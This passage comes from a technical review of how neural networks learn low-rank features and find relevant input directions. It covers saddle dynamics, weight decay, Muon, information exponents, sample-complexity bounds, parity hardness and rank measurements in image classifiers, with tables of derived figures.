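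*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) credits Andrew Saxe and co-authors with describing the sequential learning of modes in 2014. It then computes what a single gradient step does to a very wide linear network with ordinary random weights. The step adds a rank-one term, aligned with the target, to the matrix of inner products between the hidden representations of the training examples. In layer ℓ, the size of this term is proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, which is 1 in the first layer, 5 in the second and 30 in the fourth. But stronger features do not automatically improve predictions. Ridge regression on the new features only multiplies the old predictor by a constant, and if the inputs vary equally in all directions, this rescaling never beats ridge regression on the original features with a well-chosen penalty.

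### The first saddle in a deep ReLU network

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how gradient descent leaves the saddle at the origin when a ReLU follows every layer but the last. Their networks have no biases and start from very small weights. Near the origin the outputs are small, so the loss is approximately a constant plus a linear function of the outputs. Multiplying all the weights of an L-layer network by c multiplies this linear part by c^L. On such a loss, the direction of the weight vector changes much faster than its length, until it settles into an escape direction. The vector then grows along this direction at a rate that depends on what Bantzis and colleagues call the escape speed.

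Their main theorem shows that in the fastest escape direction, the squares of all singular values of layer ℓ except the largest make up a share of at most order 1/√ℓ of the sum of squared singular values. Later layers are thus closer to rank one, and their ReLUs have less effect. But the constants in the bound are large. Let X be the matrix of inputs and G the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs at zero. Even if ‖X‖_F‖G‖_F is only twice the escape speed, the bound on this share stays above 100 per cent until layer 450.

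Experiments suggest that the effect appears much earlier. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After the first saddle, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant value appeared towards the end of training.

The first layers can have higher rank, and this matters for the number of input directions. Bantzis and colleagues place eight evenly spaced points on a circle, with labels alternating between 1 and −1, and train a network with L = 3. If all three weight matrices have rank one, the escape speed is at most 0.414. A first matrix of rank 2 reaches 0.5, with a network that computes, up to sign,

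¼[|x₁| − |x₂|]₊

This function varies with both inputs, although every later matrix has rank one. The first function a deep ReLU network learns therefore need not be a single-index model. In experiments, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction.

The proof covers only this first escape, and it does not show that gradient descent finds the fastest direction. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that wide networks find it, but finding it is NP-hard even for shallow networks, so the width needed could be exponential in the worst case. They also conjecture that the later layers keep their low rank until the next saddle, and that the bottleneck rank increases from saddle to saddle. The corresponding step is easier to prove for linear networks, because weights that are exactly rank one and balanced between layers stay that way under gradient descent with very small steps. In ReLU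 networks, the layers are only approximately rank one and the balance between them is weaker.

*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) studies the whole course of training, but for activation functions smoother than the ReLU. Its theorem covers a two-layer network with K outputs, fixed output weights, uncorrelated inputs and a small orthogonal initial matrix. The theorem splits the first weight matrix into a part of rank at most 2K and a remainder, and bounds how much each gradient step can change the remainder. The initial weights and the first gradient determine the directions of the low-rank part. With one output, most of the change is confined to two input directions, however many inputs there are, as long as the gradient roughly keeps its initial leading directions. The result concerns the *change* in the weights, since the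 remainder has high rank and keeps its small initial values. In experiments with 32 inputs and four classes, the weights changed much more outside the leading directions with ReLUs than with smooth activations.

### Weight decay in deep linear networks

For deep linear networks with weight decay, a 2025 theorem follows gradient descent from ordinary random weights to a good fit. Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, trained networks to reconstruct a signal x with d coordinates from m < d measurements y = Ax. Reconstruction is possible because all the signals lie in an unknown subspace of dimension s. The theorem has three main assumptions:

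- The measurement matrix A changes the squared length of any signal in the subspace by at most a small fraction, so different signals give clearly different measurements.
- The initial weights are Gaussian with the usual scaling, which depends on the width of each layer.
- The hidden layers are wide, with a width of at least order d times factors that depend on the depth and the training signals.

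The weight decay coefficient is proportional to a chosen accuracy γ. The theorem describes two phases of training. In the first, the reconstruction error falls by a constant fraction at every step, about 3 per cent if the training signals vary equally in all directions of their subspace. In the second, the error stays of order γ, while the network's response to measurements outside the training subspace shrinks towards zero. For L = 3, a width of 1,000, d = 2m and γ = 0.01, the theorem gives a total of about 5,900 steps. A run that stops as soon as the training error levels off may therefore end long before the network has low rank.

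In the second phase, weight decay again removes the parts of the weights that the data do not determine. The gradient for W₁ is a sum of terms that each end in a training measurement y_iᵀ, so only weight decay acts on directions perpendicular to all the y_i. Most of the proof shows that the fit stays good in the meantime, even though the training problem is not convex. Laus and colleagues note that Wang and Jacot had already proved that SGD with weight decay can find low-rank solutions in deep linear networks, but had not ruled out that these solutions fit the data poorly.

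Low rank makes the reconstruction less sensitive to noise. With d = 200, m = 100, s = 5 and noise of standard deviation σ in each measurement, the theorem gives an error of about 2.2σ with weight decay, ignoring constants and terms that can be made small. Without weight decay, a network that fits the training data almost exactly has an error of at least about 11.5σ. In experiments, deeper networks suppressed the unwanted directions further, which the theorem does not explain.

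The low rank here comes from the inputs rather than the target. Ongie and Willett had already shown that lowest-cost fits are constant in directions perpendicular to the span of the training inputs, even when L = 2, and the new theorem gives a counterpart for training. It does not cover the case where the inputs span the whole space but the labels depend on only a few directions, which is where linear layers change the lowest-cost fit.

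Laus and colleagues suggest, as a natural next step, studying linear layers followed by a ReLU layer, with inputs in a union of several subspaces. They ran one such experiment at L = 5, and weight decay again made the network more robust to noise. Parts of the existing proofs would carry over. By the chain rule, the gradient for W₁ is the gradient for the whole product W_{L−1}···W₁, multiplied on the left by (W_{L−1}···W₂)ᵀ. It is still a sum of terms ending in x_iᵀ, so weight decay still removes directions outside the span of the inputs. For Gaussian inputs, Stein's lemma still shows that the target contributes nothing to the gradient for W₁ outside the central subspace.

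The hard part is controlling the rest of the training. In a linear network, the output is a linear function of the product of the weight matrices, and the proof tracks the error through the singular values of the layers. With ReLUs, the set of active units differs between examples and changes during training. In the Stein argument, the matrix H becomes (W_{L−1}···W₂)ᵀH(W_{L−1}···W₂), which can grow as the linear layers grow, so a fixed λ may not outweigh its negative part.

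More general convergence theorems do not fill this gap. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient descent with weight decay comes close to the global minimum of the training error for a broad class of networks, but they assume analytic layers, which excludes ReLUs. A small training error also does not imply a small R_L.

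### Optimisers that learn all modes at once

The order in which a network learns its modes also depends on the optimiser. Muon, which has been used to train DeepSeek-V4 and other language models, averages the gradient matrix over recent steps and takes the singular value decomposition of the average, UΣVᵀ. It then updates the weights using approximately UVᵀ, in which all the non-zero singular values are about 1. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which uses only the current gradient and computes UVᵀ exactly.

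In the two-layer linear example, Muon makes the weights a and b of every unfinished mode grow at rate 1. They start near zero, so their product is about t², and a mode of strength s is complete at t = √s. The mode of strength 1 finishes at t = 1 and the mode of strength 4 at t = 2, the reverse of the order under gradient descent. Both modes have the same size at t = 1, and the product of the weight matrices is never close to rank one. Dragutinović and colleagues prove the general version for two-layer linear networks. Muon is faster because it avoids the saddles, but it also skips the low-rank solutions that gradient descent passes on the way.

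Their most direct test of the consequences uses a linear network with seven input sources and seven output domains. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 with its own four vectors, and the network must map each number to a fixed output vector. All signals pass through a shared hidden layer with a 64 × 64 weight matrix. Training covers 14 of the 49 combinations of source and domain. SGD found a hidden matrix of rank about 4, the dimension of the underlying task, and the network was also correct on the other 35 combinations. Spectral gradient descent fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed on the unseen ones, and its hidden matrix had a much higher effective rank.

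Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in attention layers. In a simplified linear version, gradient descent learns the attention heads one at a time, while spectral gradient descent learns them together. A small transformer extrapolated to related but unseen data when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon.

Muon's updates can still have low rank. Xu and colleagues found that Muon, like gradient descent and Adam, changes the weights mostly within the small subspaces they had identified. Muon can do this without learning the modes one after another, because it can learn all the modes inside a small subspace at the same speed.

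Losing the sequence sometimes helps. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits to which they had added one pixel whose position revealed the label. They then tested it on images where the pixel pointed to the wrong digit. The network trained with Muon relied more on the pixel and less on the digit's shape than the one trained with SGD. On images without the pixel, SGD reached the higher peak accuracy when the training pixel was faint. Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, because SGD then learned the pixel first.

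## How many samples gradient descent needs to find the directions

Suppose the labels come from an index model g(Vᵀx) with r directions in the d-dimensional input space. With unlimited computing time, on the order of dr samples are enough to locate the central subspace. Gradient descent may need many more, depending mainly on the link function g. The inputs below are standard Gaussian vectors unless stated otherwise.

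### Why a fixed kernel cannot adapt

A kernel method uses a fixed similarity function k, called the kernel, to compare a new input x with each training input x_i. It predicts a weighted sum of these similarities, f(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + ··· + c_n k(x, x_n), and training sets only the coefficients c_i. A neural network behaves almost like a kernel method if its inner weights barely move during training, for example because the network is very wide and starts from large weights.

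The n functions k(x, x_i) do not depend on the target's direction, so the same functions must be used to fit targets in every direction. The space of homogeneous polynomials of degree 3 in 100 variables has 171,700 dimensions. If the inputs cover a sphere evenly, n fixed functions can account for at most about n/171,700 of the variance of the cubic part of a single-index target, on average over all directions. With 1,000 samples, that is 0.6 per cent. In general, a kernel method needs order d^p samples to learn a polynomial of degree p in d variables, even one that varies along a single direction, as Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) point out in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*.

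### What the first gradient step finds

Gradient descent can do better because it moves the inner weights towards the target's directions, and a single step already has this effect. In a shallow network aᵀσ(Wx) whose initial output is small, the first step changes row j of W by η a_j times the average of y_iσ′(w_jᵀx_i)x_i, where η is the step size. Replacing σ′ by its average value α gives

W ≈ W₀ + ηα aβᵀ, with β = (1/n)(y₁x₁ + ··· + y_n x_n)

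Jimmy Ba and co-authors proved in 2022 that this rank-one approximation becomes accurate when the numbers of inputs, samples and units grow in proportion. By Stein's lemma, the expected value of β is V E[∇g(Vᵀx)], which lies in the central subspace. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (Zhang, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how closely β aligns with the direction of a single-index model. For a ReLU link and d = 100, the correlation is 0.58 with 100 samples and 0.91 with 1,000. Ba and co-authors also showed that ridge regression on the updated features can outperform kernel methods (noted in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025).

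Every row moves along the same vector β, so this update reveals at most one direction. It reveals none if the average slope of the link is zero, as it is for |vᵀx|. Damian and colleagues therefore subtract the best linear fit from the labels first. For a ReLU unit with a weight vector w of length 1, the average of yσ′(wᵀx)x is then

(1/√(2π)) Hw, with H = E[∇²f(x)]

plus smaller terms, where f is the target. The average Hessian H maps every vector into the central subspace. Since the units start with different w, their gradients together cover the whole subspace if H has rank r.

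The signal Hw is weak. A random w has a component of only about 1/√d along any given direction, so Hw has length of order 1/√d. The random error in an average over n samples has length of order √(d/n), so the signal exceeds the error once n is larger than about d².

The theorem of Damian and colleagues requires order d²r + dr^p samples. For a polynomial of degree 4 that varies along two of 100 directions, this is 21,600 samples with all constants set to one, compared with 100 million for a kernel method. The theorem uses an unusual training procedure that takes a single gradient step on the inner weights, with weight decay strong enough to erase their initial values and leave only the gradient. It then redraws the biases at random and trains only the output weights. Once the inner weights cover the central subspace, fitting a different polynomial of the same directions takes order r^p new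 samples, regardless of d.

The condition on H excludes some simple targets, such as those with the link t³ − 3t. This link gives no linear signal, and its second derivative, 6t, averages to zero, so it gives no quadratic signal either.

### The information exponent

The Hermite polynomials make this classification precise. The first few are He₁(t) = t, He₂(t) = t² − 1, He₃(t) = t³ − 3t and He₄(t) = t⁴ − 6t² + 3. If G is a standard Gaussian variable, He_j(G) and He_k(G) are uncorrelated whenever j ≠ k. The k-th Hermite coefficient of a link g is E[g(G)He_k(G)], and the information exponent of g is the smallest k ≥ 1 with a nonzero coefficient.

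- For the ReLU, E[[G]₊G] = 1/2, so the information exponent is 1.
- For the absolute value, E[|G|G] = 0 by symmetry, but E[|G|(G² − 1)] = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so it is 2.
- For He₃, the first two coefficients are zero and the third is E[He₃(G)²] = 6, so it is 3.

The information exponent can be lower than the degree. The plain cubic t³ equals He₃(t) + 3He₁(t), so its information exponent is 1.

To see how the exponent affects training, consider one unit σ(wᵀx) with ‖w‖ = 1 and let m = vᵀw be its correlation with the target direction. If g_k and σ_k are the Hermite coefficients of the link and the activation, then

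E[g(vᵀx)σ(wᵀx)] = g₀σ₀ + g₁σ₁m + g₂σ₂m²/2! + g₃σ₃m³/3! + ···

At a random start, m is about 1/√d, or 0.1 for d = 100. If the first useful term has degree k, the average gradient towards v is proportional to m^(k−1), which is 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for k = 1, 2 and 3. A term is useful only if the activation also has a non-zero coefficient of the same degree. For example, a ReLU unit without a bias gets no average signal from a He₃ target, because the ReLU's third coefficient is zero.

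A rough calculation gives the number of samples needed. Online SGD uses each example once. With step size η, an example raises m by about ηm^(k−1) on average. It also adds a random vector of squared length about η²d to w, and rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks m by about η²dm/2. On average, m grows only if η is below about m^(k−2)/d. At that step size, doubling m takes about d·m^(−2(k−2)) examples. For k ≥ 3, the first doubling is the slowest, and starting from m = 1/√d it takes about d^(k−1) examples. For k = 2, every doubling takes about d examples, and the number of doublings grows like log d.

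Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, proved that these counts are correct up to logarithmic factors. The table sets all constants to one.

| Link | Information exponent | Order of samples | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | d | 100 | 1,000 |
| Absolute value | 2 | d log d | 460 | 6,900 |
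| He₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| He₄ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

With far fewer samples than this, the correlation m stays close to zero throughout. The matching guarantee of success requires more samples than this, by a factor of more than log d (about 5 at d = 100) for the absolute value and (log d)² (about 21) for the last two links. Once m reaches a fixed positive value, order d further samples bring it close to 1. For He₃ at d = 100, online SGD therefore uses about 99 per cent of the data on a search during which the error hardly changes.

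The theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues covers a single weight vector of fixed length that starts with m > 0, and it assumes that the average loss falls steadily as m rises to 1. In their regression examples, the unit already has the right link. Alberto Bietti and co-authors studied an unknown link in *Learning single-index models with shallow neural networks* (2022). All the units in their network share one inner weight vector and differ only in their biases, which stay at their random initial values. This lets the output weights fit g along the shared direction. Because such a network can only compute functions of index rank 0 or 1, its success does not show that an ordinary network, whose units can point anywhere, would prefer a single direction.

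### Several directions in turn

When the target depends on several directions, training can use those it has already found to find the next. The leap exponent extends the information exponent to this case. Let z₁ and z₂ be perpendicular coordinates in the central subspace. We can expand the target in products He_m(z₁)He_n(z₂). The leap to z₁ is the lowest degree at which z₁ appears alone. Once training has found z₁, the next leap counts only the degree in z₂. The leap exponent is the largest of these leaps.

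For example, z₁z₂ has leap exponent 2, because its first useful term has degree 2. Adding z₁ lowers the exponent to 1, because training finds z₁ from the linear term, and z₁z₂ is then linear in the remaining unknown z₂. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, cite earlier work that trains networks on targets of leap exponent L with order d^L samples, up to smaller factors. So z₁ + z₁z₂ is easier to learn than z₁z₂, even though it has an extra term.

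Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, follow this order of learning in detail for the target

f(x) = [v₁ᵀx]₊ + [v₂ᵀx]₊

where v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors at most 90 degrees apart. The average gradient of f is ½(v₁ + v₂), so the linear signal points along the bisector of the two vectors. Swapping v₁ and v₂ leaves f unchanged but reverses the sign of the coordinate along v₁ − v₂. That coordinate can therefore appear only in even degrees, and its leap is 2.

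Li and colleagues train two ReLU units from very small weights. Both units first turn towards the bisector of v₁ and v₂ and grow, until the network is close to a saddle where the units are identical and the network computes a function of index rank 1. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, the loss (half the mean squared error) has by then fallen from 0.66 to 0.09. The units then separate and converge to v₁ and v₂. Li and colleagues prove this convergence for almost every starting point, and also that every point with zero gradient and two non-zero units is either a saddle or a global minimum.

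For suitable small random starts, the training time until the units separate grows only like log d. The analysis uses the exact average gradient, so it doesn't give a sample count. Many proofs simplify the loss by keeping only the correlation between the target and each unit and ignoring how the units affect one another. The analysis also shows that, with unit-length weights, this simplified loss is lowest when every unit lies on the bisector, so training on it would never find the second direction.

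### Using each example more than once

Online SGD with the squared loss multiplies each label by a function of the input, so all its information about the target comes from averages of the form E[y h(x)], where the current weights determine h. Damian and colleagues derived a lower bound for any method that uses only such averages, each with a small error. They constructed polynomials of degree p that vary along one direction and for which the error must be below about d^(−p/4), up to logarithms. An average over n samples has an error of about 1/√n, which suggests that at least order d^(p/2) samples are needed. Damian and colleagues call this step from errors to samples heuristic, because sampling errors are random and the bound allows for the worst possible errors. For p = 4 and d = 100, the estimate is 10,000 samples, a hundred times fewer than the online SGD count for He₄. Smoothing the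 loss can close this gap, according to *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (Braun, Minh and Imaizumi, 2025).

Using an example twice gives access to more than these averages. Suppose a unit trains to increase yσ(wᵀx). The first update adds ηyσ′(wᵀx)x to w. When the same example returns, the unit's input has changed from wᵀx to

wᵀx + η‖x‖²yσ′(wᵀx)

Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size of order 1/d changes this input by an amount comparable to y. The second update contains y times σ′ at the new input, which also depends on y. With a smooth activation, the update therefore includes terms in y² and y³ as well as y.

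These powers can have lower information exponents than the label. For a He₃ link without noise, E[yG] = 0 but E[y³G] = 324, so cubing the label produces a linear signal. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) defines the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. It is 1 for He₃. For the absolute value it remains 2, because t and −t have the same label and therefore the same transformed label. For He₄ it falls from 4 to 2 but no further, for the same reason.

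According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Lee and co-authors (2024) proved that networks that reuse data learn single-index models of generative exponent at most 2 from about d samples, up to slowly growing factors. For He₃ at d = 100, this reduces the number of samples needed from order d² = 10,000 to order d = 100. Damian and colleagues' lower bound does not apply because reusing data gives the method access to more than E[y h(x)]. For generative exponents k above 2, a spectral method succeeds with about d^(k/2) samples, and a matching lower bound covers a broad class of efficient algorithms.

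### Learning generic targets from about d samples

Zhang, Wang and colleagues extended the single-index result to several directions. Their algorithm first trains only the inner weights of a shallow network, taking T steps of gradient descent with weight decay on one dataset. It then draws new biases and trains only the output weights on a second dataset. The units start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is zero, and their weights are very small. In this regime the units hardly affect one another, and each inner step approximately multiplies a unit's weight vector w by the matrix

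S = (1/n)(ℓ₁x₁x₁ᵀ + ··· + ℓ_n x_n x_nᵀ)

up to an overall scale. Here ℓ_i is the slope of the loss for example i when the network's output is zero. This slope depends on the label y_i, so the choice of loss transforms the label. The squared loss gives a multiple of y_i, while the Huber loss limits large values. For He₄(x₁) + He₄(x₂), the squared loss leaves S with no average signal, but the Huber loss does not.

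Multiplying repeatedly by the same matrix is power iteration, the standard way to compute leading eigenvectors. With enough samples, S has r large eigenvalues for the target's directions, between 1/κ and 1 after rescaling, and noise eigenvalues of order √(d/n). Each step shrinks the noise relative to the signal. But each step also favours the strongest target direction over the weakest, and too many steps would make all units point the same way. Up to a constant, the theorem requires

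n ≥ κ²d^(1+1/T) + κ^(2T)T²d log d

The first term controls the noise and the second protects the weakest direction. For d = 100 and κ = 1.5, with the constant set to one, the terms are:

| Inner steps T | Noise term | Weakest-direction term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,500 | 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 9,300 | 11,600 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 47,200 | 48,300 |

A single step gives the same d² requirement as Damian and colleagues found. If T grows like √(log d), the requirement becomes d times factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. The total computing time is then about d², roughly the time needed to read the data once. But these factors can be large in practice. The best total in the table is about d^2.03, and the same formula gives d^1.54 for a million inputs.

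The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and a polynomial link of fixed degree. The activation must be smooth with zero slope at the origin, which excludes the ReLU. The most restrictive assumption is that the transformed labels reveal all r directions at once through S, so the theorem does not cover targets where one direction becomes visible only after training has found another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say they do not know how to extend the result to such targets.

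In their experiments, they trained both layers together with the Adam optimiser on the target (x₁² + ½x₂²)/√2.5, using a network of four units with quadratic activations. They found that n = d^α samples were enough, with α falling towards 1 as d grew. This supports the predicted rate, but the training procedure differs from the one in the theorem, and the target has the same quadratic form as the activation.

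### Inputs that vary more in some directions

Real inputs rarely have the same variance in every direction, and this can make the search either easier or harder. Braun and colleagues train a single ReLU unit with ordinary online SGD on Gaussian inputs with covariance Q. For information exponent k ≥ 3, their requirement is of order

m₀^(−2(k−2)) · tr(Q)/(vᵀQv)

where m₀ is the initial correlation, which Braun and colleagues weight by Q. When Q is the identity, tr(Q) = d and m₀ is about 1/√d, which gives the earlier d^(k−1). Now suppose that 10 of 100 inputs have variance 1, the others have variance 0.01, and v is one of the 10. Then tr(Q) = 10.9 and m₀ is about 0.30. For k = 4 the requirement falls from a million samples to about 1,300. The theorem assumes that the inputs vary substantially along v, so it does not cover a target that depends on one of the 90 quiet inputs. It also guarantees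 only a fixed positive correlation with v, not an accurate estimate.

Unequal variances also distort the first gradient step. For Gaussian inputs with covariance Q, Stein's lemma gives the average of yx as QE[∇f(x)], which generally lies outside the central subspace. In the same example, for a randomly chosen direction v that lies mostly along the low-variance inputs, the formula of Zhang, Moniri and colleagues gives a correlation of only 0.34, even with unlimited data. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse input covariance corrects the error. The optimiser KFAC, which rescales each layer's gradient as a matrix, does this as part of its update.

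Sonthalia and colleagues studied inputs with one direction of especially high variance (a "spike"). The gradient is then often close to a matrix of rank 2, with one part that depends on the labels and another aligned with the spike. In their experiments with 1,000 input dimensions and 750 samples, the gradient had one dominant component when the spike's variance was about 5 and two when it was about 143. The label-dependent part was weaker with ReLUs than with smoother activations. A low-rank update may therefore reflect the directions in which the inputs vary most instead of those on which the target depends.

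### Reward models with a single-index target

A reward model predicts how good a language model's response is, and developers train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. If this training also penalises departures from a reference model, the best policy gives each response x a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r(x)/τ), where r is the reward and τ is a temperature. Lowering τ concentrates the policy on high-reward responses. Higuchi and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which x is a Gaussian vector and the true reward is a single-index polynomial that is bounded above.

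Because errors matter most where the reward is high, they weight the squared error of each example by e^(y/τ). At the start of training, the gradient then contains

ye^(y/τ) = y + y²/τ + y³/(2τ²) + ···

in place of y. The weighting thus supplies powers of the label, as reusing an example does, and the generative exponent again replaces the information exponent. For the link −He₄, the requirement falls from order d³ to order τ²d, up to logarithms. Doubling the temperature then quadruples the number of samples, because it weakens the y² term. The theorem also requires τ to stay above a constant that does not depend on d. Higuchi and colleagues explain that too low a temperature would make a few misleading high-reward examples dominate the updates.

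After the units have found the direction, a separate stage fits the output weights, possibly at a lower temperature. In the version where an earlier reward estimate supplies the weighting, part of the bound on the policy's loss of reward grows like τ^(−1−s/2) as the temperature τ falls, where s is the dimension of the space spanned by the target direction and all the units' weight vectors. Halving the temperature multiplies this part by 4 if s = 2 and by 64 if s = 10. Inner weights of low rank therefore give a better guarantee at low temperatures. This is only an upper bound, so a reward model with more directions doesn't necessarily produce a worse policy.

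### Parity, one direction that gradients do not reveal

When the target is a parity, finding its single direction with gradient descent can be practically impossible. The parity of an unknown set S of coordinates is a single-index model on the corners of the cube, just like the parity of all d coordinates. At fixed weights, the average gradient of the squared loss depends on S only through the averages E[y h(x)], where h is the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight.

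The parities of different sets are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, so by Parseval's identity the squares of E[y h(x)], summed over all possible sets, cannot exceed the mean square of h. With 100 coordinates there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets. If h has mean square 1, the typical size of E[y h(x)] is at most 10⁻¹⁵, which is smaller than the sampling error unless n is around 10³⁰. For a network with a billion weights trained for a billion steps, the squared signals over all 10¹⁸ gradient entries would add up to only about 10⁻¹², averaged over the possible sets. Each step would need about a trillion examples before any signal was likely to stand out from the sampling error. The obstacle is smaller when S contains only a few coordinates, because there are fewer possible sets.

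Transforming the labels does not help, because they take only the values 1 and −1, so every function of y has the form a + by. A different input distribution can help. Damian and colleagues mention earlier work in which gradient descent learned parities from unbalanced data, where the inputs pushed the gradient towards the coordinates in S. Using Gaussian elimination instead of gradient descent can also work. Without noise, each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 for membership in S, so little more than 100 random examples can be enough to recover the set.

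The argument about gradients applies to any architecture, since h can come from any network. Adding linear layers lowers the representation cost of fitting the parity function with one direction, relative to fitting it with many, but it does not make the right direction easier for gradient descent to find.

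## Measurements on networks trained on natural data

On synthetic data, Parkinson and colleagues could compare the EGOP of a trained network with that of the function that generated the data. A moderate number of linear layers brought the principal subspaces of the two EGOPs close together. For photographs or text, nobody knows the true function. Most experiments on such data also measure the rank of a matrix other than the EGOP, so they give only indirect evidence about index rank.

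### Four matrices with different ranks

In a trained classifier, "rank" can refer to any of four things:

- Weight rank is the rank of a single weight matrix.
- Feature rank is the rank of the matrix that lists a hidden layer's activations for many inputs.
- Output rank is the rank of the matrix that lists the average outputs for each class, after subtracting the average over all classes.
- Index rank is the rank of the EGOP.

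Two small networks with 20 inputs and ten classes show how far these can differ. Network A projects the input onto one direction, t = vᵀx, and feeds t to ten units, [t]₊, [t − 1]₊, ..., [t − 9]₊. If every input of class c has t = c, the activations for the ten classes are linearly independent, so the output layer can return 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Network B uses 40 units to compute the score s = |x₁| + ··· + |x₂₀|. Its output for class c is cs − c²/2, which is largest for the class whose number is nearest to s. Suppose the scores in class c average c.

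| | First weight matrix | Hidden features | Outputs across classes | EGOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Network B | 20 | 40 | 1 | 20 |

Network A has the lowest index rank possible for a non-constant function and the highest output rank possible for ten classes. Network B has the highest index rank and the lowest output rank.

### Linear layers inside image classifiers

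Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, measured feature rank. For every pair of test inputs, they computed the cosine similarity between the activations just before the final classifier, then divided the singular values of the resulting matrix by their sum. Their effective rank, which is a different measure from the effective index rank, is the entropy of these normalised values. It equals ln k when k of the values are equal and the rest are zero, so an effective rank of 2 corresponds to about 7.4 equal singular values.

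In 4,096 random draws of networks with 32 units per layer, deeper networks had lower feature rank before any training, whether or not they contained ReLUs. To check whether this starting point explained the rank after training, Huh and colleagues trained linear networks on a linear target of rank 24. Shallow networks given the same low-rank initial distribution as a 32-layer network still ended with higher feature rank. Deeper networks also ended with lower feature rank when trained with Adam, a second-order method or an evolutionary search that used no gradients.

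Some of this low rank may come from a failure to fit the data. In another of their experiments, deep ReLU networks could not fit linear functions of high rank, and the training loss grew with the network's depth and the target's rank. The theorem about lowest-cost interpolants compares only functions that fit the data, so it does not explain low rank that comes from a failure to fit.

Huh and colleagues replaced the linear maps in ordinary image classification networks with products of two, four or eight matrices. Like adding linear layers on the input side, this does not change which functions the networks can represent. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. The network for the CIFAR rows has six layers.

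| Data and network | Matrices per layer | Original | With products | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 86.9 | 89.0 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 86.9 | 88.0 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 57.0 | 61.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 57.0 | 61.5 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (8 layers) | 2 | 57.3 | 59.1 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet10 | 2 | 62.8 | 63.7 | 0.9 |
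| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 2 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |

The gains shrink as the original network gets deeper, and from ResNet34 onwards, the extra matrices lowered accuracy. Huh and colleagues reported the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. But the CIFAR gains are much larger than the variation between individual runs, which was less than 0.3 points in their comparison of regularisers on CIFAR.

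Weight decay explains little of this improvement. On CIFAR-100, the twofold product gained 4.2 points without an ℓ2 penalty and 4.1 points with one. An explicit nuclear-norm penalty on the original network gained only 1.1 points. The results are therefore better evidence for an effect of gradient descent and initial weights than for the theorem on representation cost. The extra matrices were also spread throughout the network, not only on the input side.

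A year earlier, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, found the opposite effect in a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR datasets. They kept the width the same and replaced each 3 × 3 convolution with a 3 × 3 and a 1 × 1 convolution, with no nonlinearity between them. The new network could compute the same functions, but its accuracy was significantly lower. This is consistent with the table, where the gain has almost disappeared at 18 layers, although the two studies trained ResNet-18 differently and on different data.

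Golubeva and colleagues tried to separate the effect of width from that of the number of weights. Widening the network while narrowing the inner dimension of each matrix product kept the number of weights fixed. This improved accuracy up to a point, but it typically stayed below that of the original ResNet-18. They got better results by setting a random selection of weights to zero before training and keeping them there, which let them widen the layers without adding weights. On ImageNet, increasing the width from 64 to 181 in this way, with 11.7 million weights at both widths, raised accuracy from 68.0 to 70.7 per cent. A dense network of width 181, with 90.7 million weights, reached 70.9 per cent.

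A narrow middle limits the rank of each matrix product, whereas a large random sparse matrix usually has full rank. So with a fixed number of weights, the method that did not restrict rank was more accurate. However, Golubeva and colleagues did not measure rank. They link the advantage of wide sparse networks to how closely these networks resemble an infinitely wide network at the start of training.

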